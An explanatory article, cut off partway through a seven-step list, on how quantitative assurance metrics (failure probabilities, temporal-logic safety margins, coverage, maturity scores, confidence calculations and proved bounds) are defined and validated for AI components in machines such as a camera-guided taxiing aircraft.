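# Quantitative assurance metrics for AI components in cyber-physical systems: what they measure and how to validate them

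## What is an assurance metric, and how does it differ from a performance score?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and acts on the physical world, such as a driverless car, an aircraft autopilot, a warehouse robot or an insulin pump that doses from a glucose reading. Many of these systems now include an AI component, also called a learning-enabled component, whose behaviour was learned from data rather than written as rules by engineers. An assurance metric is a number offered as evidence that such a machine will behave acceptably. It expresses how far, or with what confidence, a precisely stated property of the machine holds.

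An assurance metric is usually part of a larger document called an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use. Regulators often want one where a failure could kill. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), an overview of safety assurance for cyber-physical systems, describes an assurance case as a collection of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that an aircraft will not leave the runway. The evidence might be 5,000 simulated landings, and the argument would have to include reasons to think those results apply to real landings.

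Much of the evidence comes from runs, which are trials of the whole system, simulated or real, from start to finish. In a closed-loop run, the component's outputs change what it senses next. For example, a steering command moves the car, which changes the next camera image. In an open-loop test, testers feed the component recorded images and score its outputs.

The conditions of the runs also matter. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system should work, for example daylight, a wet or dry runway, and wind up to some limit. The operational profile adds a probability distribution for how often each situation comes up. Two airports can share a domain but have very different profiles if one has fog most mornings.

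### The taxiing aircraft

Asaadi, Denney and Pai developed their account of assurance metrics on an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway centreline. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023), first presented in 2019, covers the AI component. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) covers the whole aircraft.

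A camera on the wing points towards the nose. Its colour images, 360 by 200 pixels, go into a convolutional neural network (a kind of network built for images) with around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The network estimates the cross-track error, which is the distance from the nose wheel to the centreline, with a sign for left or right. It also estimates the heading error, which is the angle between where the aircraft points and where the runway points. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer the aircraft. The network is the only AI component in the loop, since nothing in the controller is learned.

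The pilots consulted by the industrial partner set the performance objective, which became a limit of 2 m either side of the centreline. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, measure cross-track error from the aircraft's long axis rather than from the nose wheel. This choice matters because an aircraft at an angle to the centreline can be within the limit under one definition and outside it under the other.

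### From attribute to property to measure

The two taxiing papers build their numbers in the same order. They start from a dependability attribute, a broad quality such as reliability or safety. An attribute is too vague to compute, so the next step is an assurance property: a proposition or quantity definite enough that the facts could settle it. The assurance measure then puts a probability, or a probability distribution, on that property. ("Assurance measure" is their term for an assurance metric.)

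| Level | Attribute | Assurance property | Assurance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Reliability | The network's estimate of cross-track error is accurate | Probability distribution of the sensor error |
| System | Reliability | The aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline | Probability that the true cross-track error is under 2 m |
| System | Safety | The aircraft does not veer off the side of the runway | Probability that the true offset stays under half the runway's width |

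At component level, Asaadi and colleagues treat the network as a sensor whose error is the estimate minus the true value. Besides accuracy, they list stability (how much the error drifts over a sequence of images) and robustness (how much the estimate varies under abnormal inputs). Precision, a standard property of physical sensors, is not meaningful for a single image, because a trained network with fixed parameters always gives the same answer to the same image. They had no accuracy requirement to test against, so their measure is the whole distribution of the error. Given a requirement, such as an error under half a metre, one could calculate the probability of meeting it from that distribution.

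The system-level measure is Pr(|CTE| < 2 m), where CTE is the *actual* cross-track error. In operation, the aircraft has only the network's estimate, so if the network wrongly outputs 0.2 m, the aircraft will appear to be within the 2 m limit even if it isn't. Ground truth, the actual state against which one judges an output, is easy to get in a simulator but much harder on a real runway.

Component-level results do not by themselves establish system-level properties. The component paper leaves the link between sensor error and the 2 m property to future work, and the system paper notes that an aircraft with an accurate network can still break the limit.

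Denney and Pai later drew a distinction that is useful for interpreting any reported figure, though it conflicts with the earlier vocabulary. They define a "measure" as a raw observable, a "metric" as something computed from measures, and an "indicator" as a metric together with a threshold and an exposure. For example, the count of sideways runway overruns is a metric, while "at most one overrun in a million taxi operations" is an indicator. Only an indicator can be met or missed. They also separate the hazard (the aircraft exceeds its allowed offset) from the consequence (it leaves the runway), with emergency braking as a barrier between the two. A 2 m violation is a warning that something has gone wrong, but most violations need not lead to an overrun.

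### Why test accuracy is not yet an assurance metric

Suppose the network's developer reports a mean error of 0.3 m on 10,000 images not used in training. This performance score is useful for choosing between two networks, but it supports almost no conclusion about what will happen on the runway.

For a start, no hazard is attached to it. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, complains that the relation between safety objectives and model metrics is often unclear, and works one case through from the top. His system warns pilots who taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The hazard is a missing alert, and the safety assessment allows the AI component to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if at least 6 of them show a detection, so it fails when 7 or more are misses. If each image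 is missed independently with probability *p*, the chance of failure is the binomial sum

Pr(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12.

This reaches the allowed 0.0002 at *p* ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1. A detector that misses one image in ten would therefore be good enough here. In a system that acted on a single image, the same detector would exceed the allowed value by a factor of 500. Whether its accuracy is acceptable depends only on the hazard and the design around the component.

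The formula's weak point is its assumption that misses are independent across frames. Successive video frames look alike, so if low sun causes a miss in one frame, it will probably cause misses in the next eleven. Pai acknowledges this. He uses the formula only to set requirements and insists that engineers verify them on realistic, correlated data. That seems right, but it means that a per-image miss rate under 0.1 is not enough to show that the system meets its target.

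A test score also depends on which images are in the test set. Pai defines a model's failure probability as the sum, over all inputs the model gets wrong, of each input's probability of occurring in use. The same network therefore has a different failure probability if those input probabilities change. As an invented example, suppose a network fails on 0.1% of images in clear daylight and 10% at dusk. On a test set with 5% dusk images, its failure rate is about 0.6%. At an airport where half the taxiing happens at dusk, it is about 5%. Stating the network's failure rate in use therefore requires an operational profile.

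Then there is the question of how much data stands behind the number. An observed error rate is an estimate, and an assurance metric should come with some statement of how far off the estimate could be, such as a confidence bound (a limit, computed from data, that lies on the safe side of the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments). Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, to get the number *n* of independent samples that keeps the gap between observed and true error below ε except with probability δ:

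*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, this gives 26,393 images. He calls the figure pessimistic because the inequality assumes nothing about the distribution of the data. But the images must be independent and representative of use, and consecutive frames from one afternoon's taxiing would meet neither condition.

The closed loop is probably the hardest of these gaps to close, because more test images cannot close it. For example, the taxiing aircraft could use either of two networks (the figures are again invented). The first is always wrong by half a metre in the same direction, so the controller holds the aircraft half a metre off the centreline, well inside the limit. The second has no error except during two seconds of a 100-second taxi, when it mistakes a strip of repaired tarmac for the centreline and is wrong by 3 m. Its mean error is 0.06 m, about an eighth of the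 first network's. But at 25 knots, with the aircraft turned five degrees off the runway heading, it moves more than 2 m sideways in those two seconds and breaks the property, even though the second network has the better score.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that an open-loop test scores a driving model in situations an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations its own actions produce. A recording by a good driver contains few images from the wrong side of the lane, so an open-loop test gives little evidence of how a model would behave after drifting there.

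Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on longer and more complex simulated routes and found an even worse correlation between prediction error and driving performance than earlier studies had. They attribute this to compounding errors, to data in which almost nothing happens, and to the error measure, which can give the same score to steering wrongly into an empty lane and into an occupied one.

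Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than others. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared driving models' published open-loop and closed-loop results. For seven models, the distance between predicted and recorded path had no significant rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score. They report a correlation of −0.36, though the seven pairs of results they print give a value nearer −0.14; a good predictor would be close to −1. A newer open-loop score, which checks for collisions and for leaving the drivable area, had a correlation of 0.90 over eight models. Eight is a small sample, and the two rankings still differed in places. The model with the best collision and road-keeping figures came third on the open-loop score and fifth in closed loop, because it drove too slowly.

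That last case also shows that a closed-loop test does not automatically produce an assurance metric. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalty factors, 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for driving too slowly. Two slow-driving penalties multiply to 0.49, so they lower the score slightly more than hitting one pedestrian does. The score may be a sensible way to rank research models, but nobody could use it in an assurance case as evidence that the car will not hit people.

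### Where the demand came from

Aviation has long set numerical safety targets for hardware. But as Pai explains, the prevailing guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require a rigorous development process, which is stricter where the possible harm is worse. That approach suits code that engineers write to a specification and can inspect line by line, but it is much less clear what it establishes about two million parameters set by training.

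The push for a quantitative measure came largely from the American military. In August 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, announced a programme called Assured Autonomy. DARPA (2017) argued that proving an autonomous system as safe as a human-operated one would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, if trials were the only method. It said simulation reduced that number but offered "very little confidence" about rare, severe events. The programme was to produce tools that yield "a measure of assurance" that could evolve with the system. DARPA's programme page, *Assured Autonomy*, calls the goal continual assurance, which engineers give provisionally at design time, then monitor and update in operation. The two taxiing papers came out of this programme.

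The day before the announcement, the program's manager, Sandeep Neema, briefed prospective bidders. His slides, *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), include an "assurance measure" in the architecture, along with the monitors and guards that watch the system while it runs, but give no formula for it. The slides put the baseline for assurance at 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials. The target was to cut that number to 10% of the baseline in the first phase, 1% in the second and 0.1% in the third, which would leave 10 to 100 trials. The monitors' computing overhead would also fall from 50% to 10%.

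These figures were illustrations for bidders, who were to devise their own metrics, and not results. The slide is marked "illustration purposes". The U.S. Department of Defense's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a short project notice from near the end of the schedule, restates the goal and reports no trial counts. The targets also don't specify what the trials would have to establish. A hundred independent trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 3%, at 95% confidence. For rarer failures, most of the assurance would have to come from simulation, mathematical proof or monitoring, and someone would have to show that those methods were adequate.

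### Two separate questions

Suppose a developer reports that the taxiing aircraft stays within 2 m with probability 0.999. That number could be the share of whole taxi runs with no violation, the share of seconds spent inside the limit, or a degree of belief about where the aircraft is now, given the last few camera images. If it is the share of seconds, and each second is independent of the others, only about 74% of five-minute taxi runs would stay inside the limit throughout.

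The number may still be wrong if the simulator renders wet tarmac badly, there are too few runs, or the assumed mix of weather doesn't match the airport's.

Whether a metric measures the right quantity and whether its value is accurate are separate questions, which need different people and different remedies. A mean image error can be correct to three decimal places but have little to do with whether an aircraft leaves the runway. If the simulated tyres grip too well, an overrun probability can be wrong by a factor of ten, even though it is exactly the quantity a regulator wants. Running another million simulations would reduce the statistical error in both figures but fix neither problem.

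## What kinds of number can summarise assurance, and what does each one measure?

Assurance metrics come in at least eight kinds. They have different units, and each leaves something out.

| Kind | Unit | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | Chance per run, per hour or per operation | How often will the system violate the property in use? | Situations missing from the simulator or the operational profile |
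| Safety margin | Unit of the measured quantity, such as metres | How close did this run come to a violation? | How often such a run occurs |
| Component error | Metres, degrees, share of signs missed | How far are the component's outputs from ground truth? | What the rest of the system does with the error |
| Coverage | Per cent | How much of the code, the network or the operating conditions did the tests exercise? | Whether the behaviour was right |
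| Runtime confidence | Probability or score, updated during operation | How likely is the property to hold now? | Faults that mislead the monitor as well as the component |
| Relative risk | Ratio | Is the system more dangerous than a reference, such as a human driver? | Whether the reference is safe enough |
| Proved bound | Unit of the bounded quantity, often a probability | What is the worst that can happen in a formal model? | Differences between the model and the machine |
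| Score of the evidence | Points, a level, or a degree of belief | How complete or convincing is the case for the system? | How the machine actually behaves |

One test campaign can produce several of these numbers. From 1,000 simulated runs of the taxiing aircraft, engineers could report the share of runs that broke the 2 m limit, the smallest distance to the limit in each run, the network's mean error, and the share of planned weather conditions they had tried. The aircraft could look good on three of these measures and bad on the fourth, even if all four figures were correct.

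### Safety margins

A safety margin measures how close a system came to failing, which a pass or fail verdict does not record. An aircraft that strayed as far as 1.99 m from the centreline and one that stayed within 0.2 m of it both pass, but the first has a smaller margin.

For requirements about behaviour over time, engineers usually define the margin through temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a version for measured quantities such as speed or position. In STL the taxiing requirement is

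G[0,T] (|CTE| < 2 m),

where G means "always", [0,T] is the duration of the run and CTE is the cross-track error. The robustness of a run is a number that replaces the verdict. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, compute it from the inside of the formula outwards:

- A comparison such as |CTE| < 2 becomes the distance to the threshold, 2 − |CTE|, which is negative once the aircraft breaks the limit.
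- "Not" flips the sign.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Here is a short invented run, sampled once a second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTE (m) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 − \|CTE\| (m) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

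The robustness of "always within 2 m" is the smallest entry in the bottom row, 0.4 m. If the aircraft had reached 2.3 m at second 2, the robustness would have been −0.3 m.

The same rules also handle more complex requirements. Suppose that whenever the aircraft is more than 1 m off course, it must return to within 0.5 m in the next three seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the value at each second is the larger of 1 − |CTE| and the highest value of 0.5 − |CTE| over the next three seconds. The result for the run is the smallest of these values, which is 0.1 m, at second 1. A disturbance of just over 0.1 m could break the requirement by pushing the offset past 1 m then and keeping it above 0.5 m until second 4.

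Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, interpret the robustness of a run as its distance from the nearest conceivable run with the opposite verdict, where the distance between two runs is the largest gap between them at any moment. If a passing run has a robustness of 0.4 m, every run less than 0.4 m away also passes. This is useful where engineers can bound the disturbances. If gusts and worn tyres can shift an aircraft by at most 0.3 m from its simulated path, a single passing simulation with a robustness of 0.4 m shows that all the disturbed versions of that run pass too.

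The step-by-step rules do not always give this distance. Fainekos and Pappas use the example of a signal that sits at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The two ranges together cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by 2 before failing, but the rules give 1. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the computed value never overstates the true distance. This error is cautious for a passing run, but for a failing run it can make the violation look milder than it was. The computed value is exact for passing runs of requirements built only from "and" and "always", such as the 2 m limit.

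They also warn that the aircraft can move further off the centreline between samples than the recorded offsets show. At 25 knots and five degrees off the runway heading, it moves sideways at about 1.1 m per second. Between samples taken a second apart, it could move up to 0.55 m beyond the larger of the two recorded offsets and return. A sampled margin of 0.4 m therefore does not by itself show that the aircraft stayed within the limit. At ten samples a second, the possible excursion falls to about 6 cm, so the margin is ample.

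A margin in metres also ignores duration. A run that touches 2.1 m for a tenth of a second and one that stays at 2.1 m for a minute both score −0.1 m. Donzé and colleagues distinguish robustness in space from robustness in time, which is roughly how much earlier or later events could happen without changing the verdict. Their algorithm computes robustness in space in time proportional to the number of samples, so it adds little computation to each simulation.

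Robustness is particularly useful in falsification, the deliberate search for a run that breaks a requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) includes a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The search varies the throttle and the brake, and the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed reached. If one throttle pattern gives a robustness of 40 and another gives 15, that is a reason to continue the search from the second, which came closer to the limit. Pass/fail results would not show this difference because both runs pass.

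Robustness becomes hard to interpret when a requirement mixes physical units. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 2 m of the centreline and within 10 degrees of the runway heading, and its smallest margins were 0.4 m and 6 degrees. The robustness of two conditions joined by "and" is the smaller margin, here 0.4. If the offset is measured in centimetres instead, the margins are 40 and 6, and the robustness is 6. The sign is the same either way, but the size no longer has a physical meaning. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, note that this limitation comes with the standard definition for STL. They suggest first scaling each quantity by its known operating range, which helps, though someone still has to choose the ranges.

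Searches for failures have the same problem. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a car that must either stay below a speed of 50 for ten seconds or exceed an engine speed of 2,700 rpm at some point in the first thirty seconds. In a run that peaks at a speed of 5 and 1,000 rpm, the two margins are 45 and −1,700. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the scale problem, in which one signal's margin can completely mask the other's and the search's performance can depend on the signals' units.

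### Why the worst margin is not a probability

A large worst margin across many simulation runs does not necessarily mean that failure is unlikely. In an invented example, two aircraft must stay within 2 m of the centreline. The first has emergency braking that always stops it before it is 1.95 m away, so it never fails, and its worst margin over 1,000 runs is 0.05 m. The second usually keeps very close to the centreline, but in one run in 2,000 its network misidentifies a strip of repaired tarmac as the line and steers it past the limit. A batch of 1,000 runs has about a 61% chance of containing no such failure, and the second aircraft's worst margin might then be 0.9 m, even though it is the one that can fail.

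Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, show what the worst margin does support. They treat the robustness of each run as a random draw from an unknown distribution. After *N* independent draws, one can claim that at least a share 1 − ε of all runs have a margin no smaller than the worst one observed. The confidence in that claim is at least

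1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

With 300 runs and ε = 1%, this confidence is 95%. So if the worst of 300 margins is 0.4 m, engineers can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs break the 2 m limit. A worst margin of 1.9 m would support the same statement about the 2 m limit, because the probability depends only on the number of runs and how the engineers drew them. Akella and colleagues tried the method on three known distributions, with 5,000 samples each time, and the bound held in all 360 trials.

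This kind of statement requires random draws. A falsifier picks each run because it looks likely to fail, so the worst margin it finds cannot support such a statement. The meaning of the 1% also depends on the distribution. Akella and colleagues draw starting conditions and controller settings uniformly, so the 1% is a share of the possible conditions, not of the taxi operations at an airport. It would be a failure probability in use only if the draws followed the operational profile.

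Donzé and colleagues think that passing every test by a large margin can add confidence when the tests cover only part of what could happen. That seems right where a small change in conditions, such as a slightly stronger wind, produces a small change in behaviour. The argument is much weaker for a neural network, whose output can change sharply between two images that a person could hardly tell apart.

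### Coverage of code, neurons and conditions

Coverage is the share of a countable set of items that the tests have exercised. It measures the tests, and only indirectly the system, and the choice of items to count matters a great deal.

Developers test conventional flight software against its requirements and use coverage to measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the code (Goodloe, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*). For the most critical software, the DO-178C guidelines call for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). This requires tests to reach every entry and exit point, make every decision come out both ways, make every condition within a decision both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

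That last requirement catches errors that the others can miss. For example, a rule might apply the brakes if the aircraft is faster than 30 knots *and* on the ground, *or* if the pilot presses the pedal. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, are enough to make each condition and the overall result both true and false. But a program with "or" typed in place of "and" would pass both tests. MC/DC needs four tests here. In one of them, the aircraft is slow and on the ground with the pedal up, so the brakes should stay off, but the faulty program applies them.

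Measuring MC/DC reveals code that no requirement-based test reaches, which means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. Even full MC/DC does not show whether the requirements were right.

None of this works well for a neural network. The program that runs the taxiing network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so processing a single photograph executes almost all the code. The network's two million parameters determine how it responds to each image. Researchers therefore tried measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output passes a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and "not very meaningful".

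There is good reason to agree with him, because a branch in flight software exists to meet some requirement, so an engineer who finds an unexecuted branch knows what to look for, while a single neuron has no requirement attached. Neuron coverage also reaches 100% quickly. A few hundred daylight images might activate every neuron in the earlier invented network, which fails a hundred times more often at dusk than in clear daylight. Adding a thousand dusk images would then expose the problem without changing the coverage figure.

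A fair test of whether higher neuron coverage goes with finding more faults compares test sets with the same number of images. Larger test sets tend to activate more neurons and reveal more faults, so coverage and the number of faults found would rise together even if coverage contributed nothing. Goodloe describes testing techniques borrowed from conventional software as still being evaluated for neural networks. He adds that without a good coverage metric or a precise specification, engineers cannot show by testing that a network does what it should and nothing else.

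A third option is to count operating conditions. Engineers divide the operational design domain into factors and check which combinations the tests have covered. For the taxiing aircraft, the factors might be light (day, dusk, night), surface (dry, wet, snow), wind (calm, moderate, strong) and paint (fresh, worn, partly covered). These four give 81 combinations, and eight such factors would give 6,561. To keep the number of runs manageable, testers often require only that every pair of values from different factors, such as dusk and worn paint, occur together in at least one run. Nine well-chosen runs cover all 54 pairs in the four-factor example.

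This kind of coverage is useful because its gaps are easy to interpret. An airport operator can understand "no runs at dusk on a wet surface", and a test team can act on it. Checking for such gaps would have revealed the missing dusk images. However, the measure depends on which factors are listed. If nobody thought of low sun shining straight into the camera, the tests can reach 100% coverage without including it. A combination also counts as covered after one run, whether or not the aircraft stayed on the centreline.

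Random sampling partly avoids the explosion of combinations. The formula of Akella and colleagues contains no term for the number of factors, so 300 uniform random draws without a violation support the claim that at most 1% of the conditions, by volume, lead to failure, whether there are four factors or 40. Neither this figure nor a coverage percentage reflects how often each condition occurs in use.

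### Checklists and maturity scores

Some numbers summarise the documentation of how an organisation develops and operates its system. One is an index, for which an assessor works through a list of questions about these practices and calculates the share of satisfactory answers. A maturity score goes further and grades how well established each practice is, from improvised to routinely monitored and improved.

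*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) presents a method of this type for AI-enabled cyber-physical systems. The method breaks ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, into 159 audit questions. For each question, the assessor records whether the organisation conforms and then scores five dimensions from 0 to 4: traceability, operationalisation (whether staff consistently do what the documents prescribe), monitoring, improvement, and integration across the layers of the system. A practice counts as "high assurance" if its mean score on the last three dimensions is at least 2.5.

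They tried it on Meridian Robotics, a fictional operator of mobile robots for which they wrote a full set of company documents. Of the 159 items, 143 conformed, or 89.9%. Only 49 of those 143 rated as high assurance. Surve and colleagues then changed the definition and left every underlying score alone:

| Definition of "high assurance" | Items | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of three dimensions at least 2.75 | 32 | 22.4% |
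| Mean of three at least 2.5, and no dimension below 2 | 43 | 30.1% |
| Mean of three at least 2.5 (baseline) | 49 | 34.3% |
| Mean of three at least 2.25 | 63 | 44.1% |
| Mean of all five at least 2.5 | 66 | 46.2% |

Most conforming items fall short under every definition, but the number that qualify doubles from the strictest definition to the loosest, and the evidence does not show which definition is correct. The second row shows that six items in the baseline "high" group scored below 2 in at least one dimension. This is possible because an average lets a high score in one dimension offset a low score in another. An item with no evidence of monitoring would still qualify if it had full marks for improvement and integration (0, 4 and 4 average 2.67).

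The table probably understates how far such a figure could move, because it varies only the last step. One analyst wrote the questions, and Surve and colleagues do not test whether two assessors would give the same scores. The figure also depends on the mix of questions. In the Meridian case, 127 of the 159 items concern governance, and only 32 cover the layers of the machine, from sensors to human supervision. So the company could reach 89.9% conformity even though it did not monitor how its AI models performed in service and had only partly checked a perception model bought from a supplier.

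The paper applies the method to the Cruise robotaxi accident of October 2023, in which a car dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it. The public record contained enough information to assess only 51 questions, and 50 of those were marked as failures to conform. The paper attributes this to accident reports' focus on what went wrong. It claims only that the method shows where audit evidence calls for deeper technical work, and that it doesn't replace testing. For that purpose, the individual entries are more useful than the percentage.

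### Confidence in an assurance argument

A more ambitious score quantifies confidence in the assurance argument itself. Each supporting claim gets a degree of belief, and rules combine these into a degree of belief in the top claim.

The Bayesian version uses ordinary probabilities. Suppose the claim that the aircraft keeps within its limit rests on three others: the simulator is faithful (0.95), the assumed weather matches the airport's (0.9), and the statistics are sound (0.99). If the claim needs all three and they are independent, the confidence in it is their product, about 0.85. New evidence can change these inputs. If an engineer initially gives the simulator a 0.5 probability of being faithful, and it then passes a check that a faithful simulator passes 90% of the time and a poor one 30%, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Engineers can drop the assumption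 of independence by drawing a network of dependencies, but then somebody must supply the conditional probabilities. A claim with five yes-or-no supports needs 32 of them, and most will be expert guesses.

Dempster–Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An expert can assign a belief of 0.6 to "the simulator is faithful" and leave the other 0.4 uncommitted, without saying that the simulator is 40% likely to be poor. If a second expert assigns 0.7 and leaves 0.3 uncommitted, the combination rule multiplies the uncommitted parts to get 0.12, and the combined belief rises to 0.88.

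These calculations can go wrong. If both experts read the same validation report, the 0.88 includes the same evidence twice. Strong disagreement can also produce strange results. Suppose two experts are explaining why an aircraft swerved. One assigns 0.99 to the camera and 0.01 to a tyre, and the other assigns 0.99 to the controller and 0.01 to a tyre. Dempster's rule discards every combination in which they contradict each other and rescales the rest, so the tyre is treated as the certain cause even though both experts thought it very unlikely.

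The result can also depend on how the argument is divided into claims. Twenty independent claims at 0.95 each multiply to 0.36. Merging them into five broader claims, still rated at 0.95 each, raises the product to 0.77 without any new evidence. Averaging avoids this but has a worse fault, because it can hide a critical claim rated at zero. If nineteen claims are at 0.95 and the claim that the brakes work is at zero, the mean is still 0.90.

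An example in which a rule gives a sensible answer is therefore weak evidence for the rule. The usual check on stated probabilities is calibration, which measures how closely they match how often the claims turn out true. That requires many comparable arguments with known outcomes, but an assurance case usually concerns one system and one decision. Despite these objections, the calculation can at least show how far the top figure moves when each input is changed in turn. In the three-claim example, the weather assumption has the most room for improvement, so that is where to collect more data.

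### Proved bounds

A proved bound is a limit derived mathematically from a formal model of the system and its environment. It holds for every behaviour the model allows, whereas testing checks only a sample of the system's behaviours.

A toy version of the taxiing aircraft shows the idea. Let *e* be the true offset, and let *d* be the network's error, which we assume never exceeds half a metre in either direction. Once a second, the controller removes half of the offset that the network reports:

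*e*(next) = *e* − ½(*e* + *d*) = ½*e* − ½*d*.

If *e* is within 2 m now, then a second later it is at most 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 m. That is still within 2 m, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. The aircraft therefore stays inside the limit for any sequence of errors the assumption permits, which no number of simulated runs could establish.

But the proof depends on its assumptions. If a strip of repaired tarmac makes the network wrong by 3 m for two seconds, the toy aircraft moves from the centreline to 1.5 m off and then to 2.25 m. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to that aircraft because the network's error violates the assumptions.

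Proofs can also bound probabilities. One method is to find a function of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 wherever the system has failed, and does not rise on average from one moment to the next. If the function starts at 0.001, the chance that the system ever fails is at most 0.001. Such a function, called a supermartingale, serves as a certificate, which may be very hard to find but is much easier to check.

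The assumption about *d* is the difficult part when the component is learned. Goodloe surveys tools that try to prove properties of networks directly. A typical property is local robustness, which means that changing a given input by less than some δ never alters the network's classification. He reports that the tools work very well on small examples but are hard to scale up, and he thinks the lack of a precise property to prove is a bigger obstacle. Engineers can write down what a collision-avoidance system should do because they have built such systems by conventional means. Nobody has a formal definition of what a centreline looks like to a camera in all weathers and with worn paint, so engineers cannot yet state "the error is below half a metre on every image of a runway" in a form that a theorem prover can use.

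### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The most prominent attempt to extend proved bounds to real systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the programme's thesis, describes three ingredients. The first is a mathematical model of the system and its environment, which may mix software, physics, chance and neural networks. The second is a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The third is a certificate showing that the system in the model meets the specification. AI agents would do most of the search for certificates, and a small trusted program would check the certificates, so no one would have to trust the agents.

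For a physical system, Ammann envisages a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of all three together. The certificate's guarantees are relative to the model, and they assume that the model is accurate, the specification is adequate, the checker and its axioms are sound, and the installed system matches the one in the proof. Ammann acknowledges this, writing that as proofs become easier to produce, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit most carefully. The programme funds work on helping people do this, and on monitors that compare incoming observations with the model.

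The scope of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has changed a good deal since the first thesis in early 2024. The original plan was to show frontier AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit body to develop the machine learning, but it cancelled that part and moved the money into the mathematical tools. It then changed the applications work, which had focused on cyber-physical systems such as energy networks. According to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, first-phase projects will run to completion, but the planned second call for cyber-physical projects will not go ahead, and the main focus is now cybersecurity.

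ARIA's explanation is that frontier AI advanced faster than it had projected, which made cybersecurity more urgent. Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Neither says that proofs about physical machines were tried and failed. Still, this method is easier to apply to software, because a program's source code can itself serve as most of the model, whereas a model of an aircraft has to include tyres, wind and light. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA currently calls for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated threats and assumptions. A separate team will attack each finished system, which will test the assumptions, as the proof cannot. Ammann still lists medical-device controllers, robots and aircraft flight dynamics as possible later applications, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

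## How is a failure probability computed from simulated runs?

When engineers cannot prove a bound, they can estimate a failure probability by sampling. They simulate the system many times under randomly drawn conditions, count the violations, and use that count to work out how high the failure probability could be. For the taxiing aircraft, this takes seven steps.

1. Fix the assurance property and its unit. Here a run is one five-minute taxi, and it fails if the true cross-track error reaches 2 m at any moment. The unit needs some thought. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.
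2. Write down the operational profile: how often dusk, rain, crosswind and worn paint occur at the airports in question, and which of them occur together. If fog usually comes with calm air, drawing fog and wind separately would produce too many foggy gales.
3. Draw scenarios at random from that profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, separate such testing, which assesses reliability, from testing that hunts for faults.
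4. Run the closed loop for each scenario, using the exact version of the network that will go into service.
5. Judge each run against the simulator's ground truth, by a rule fixed in advance. The rule should cover runs in which the simulator itself crashes, since dropping those could hide violations. The cautious choice is to count them as failures.
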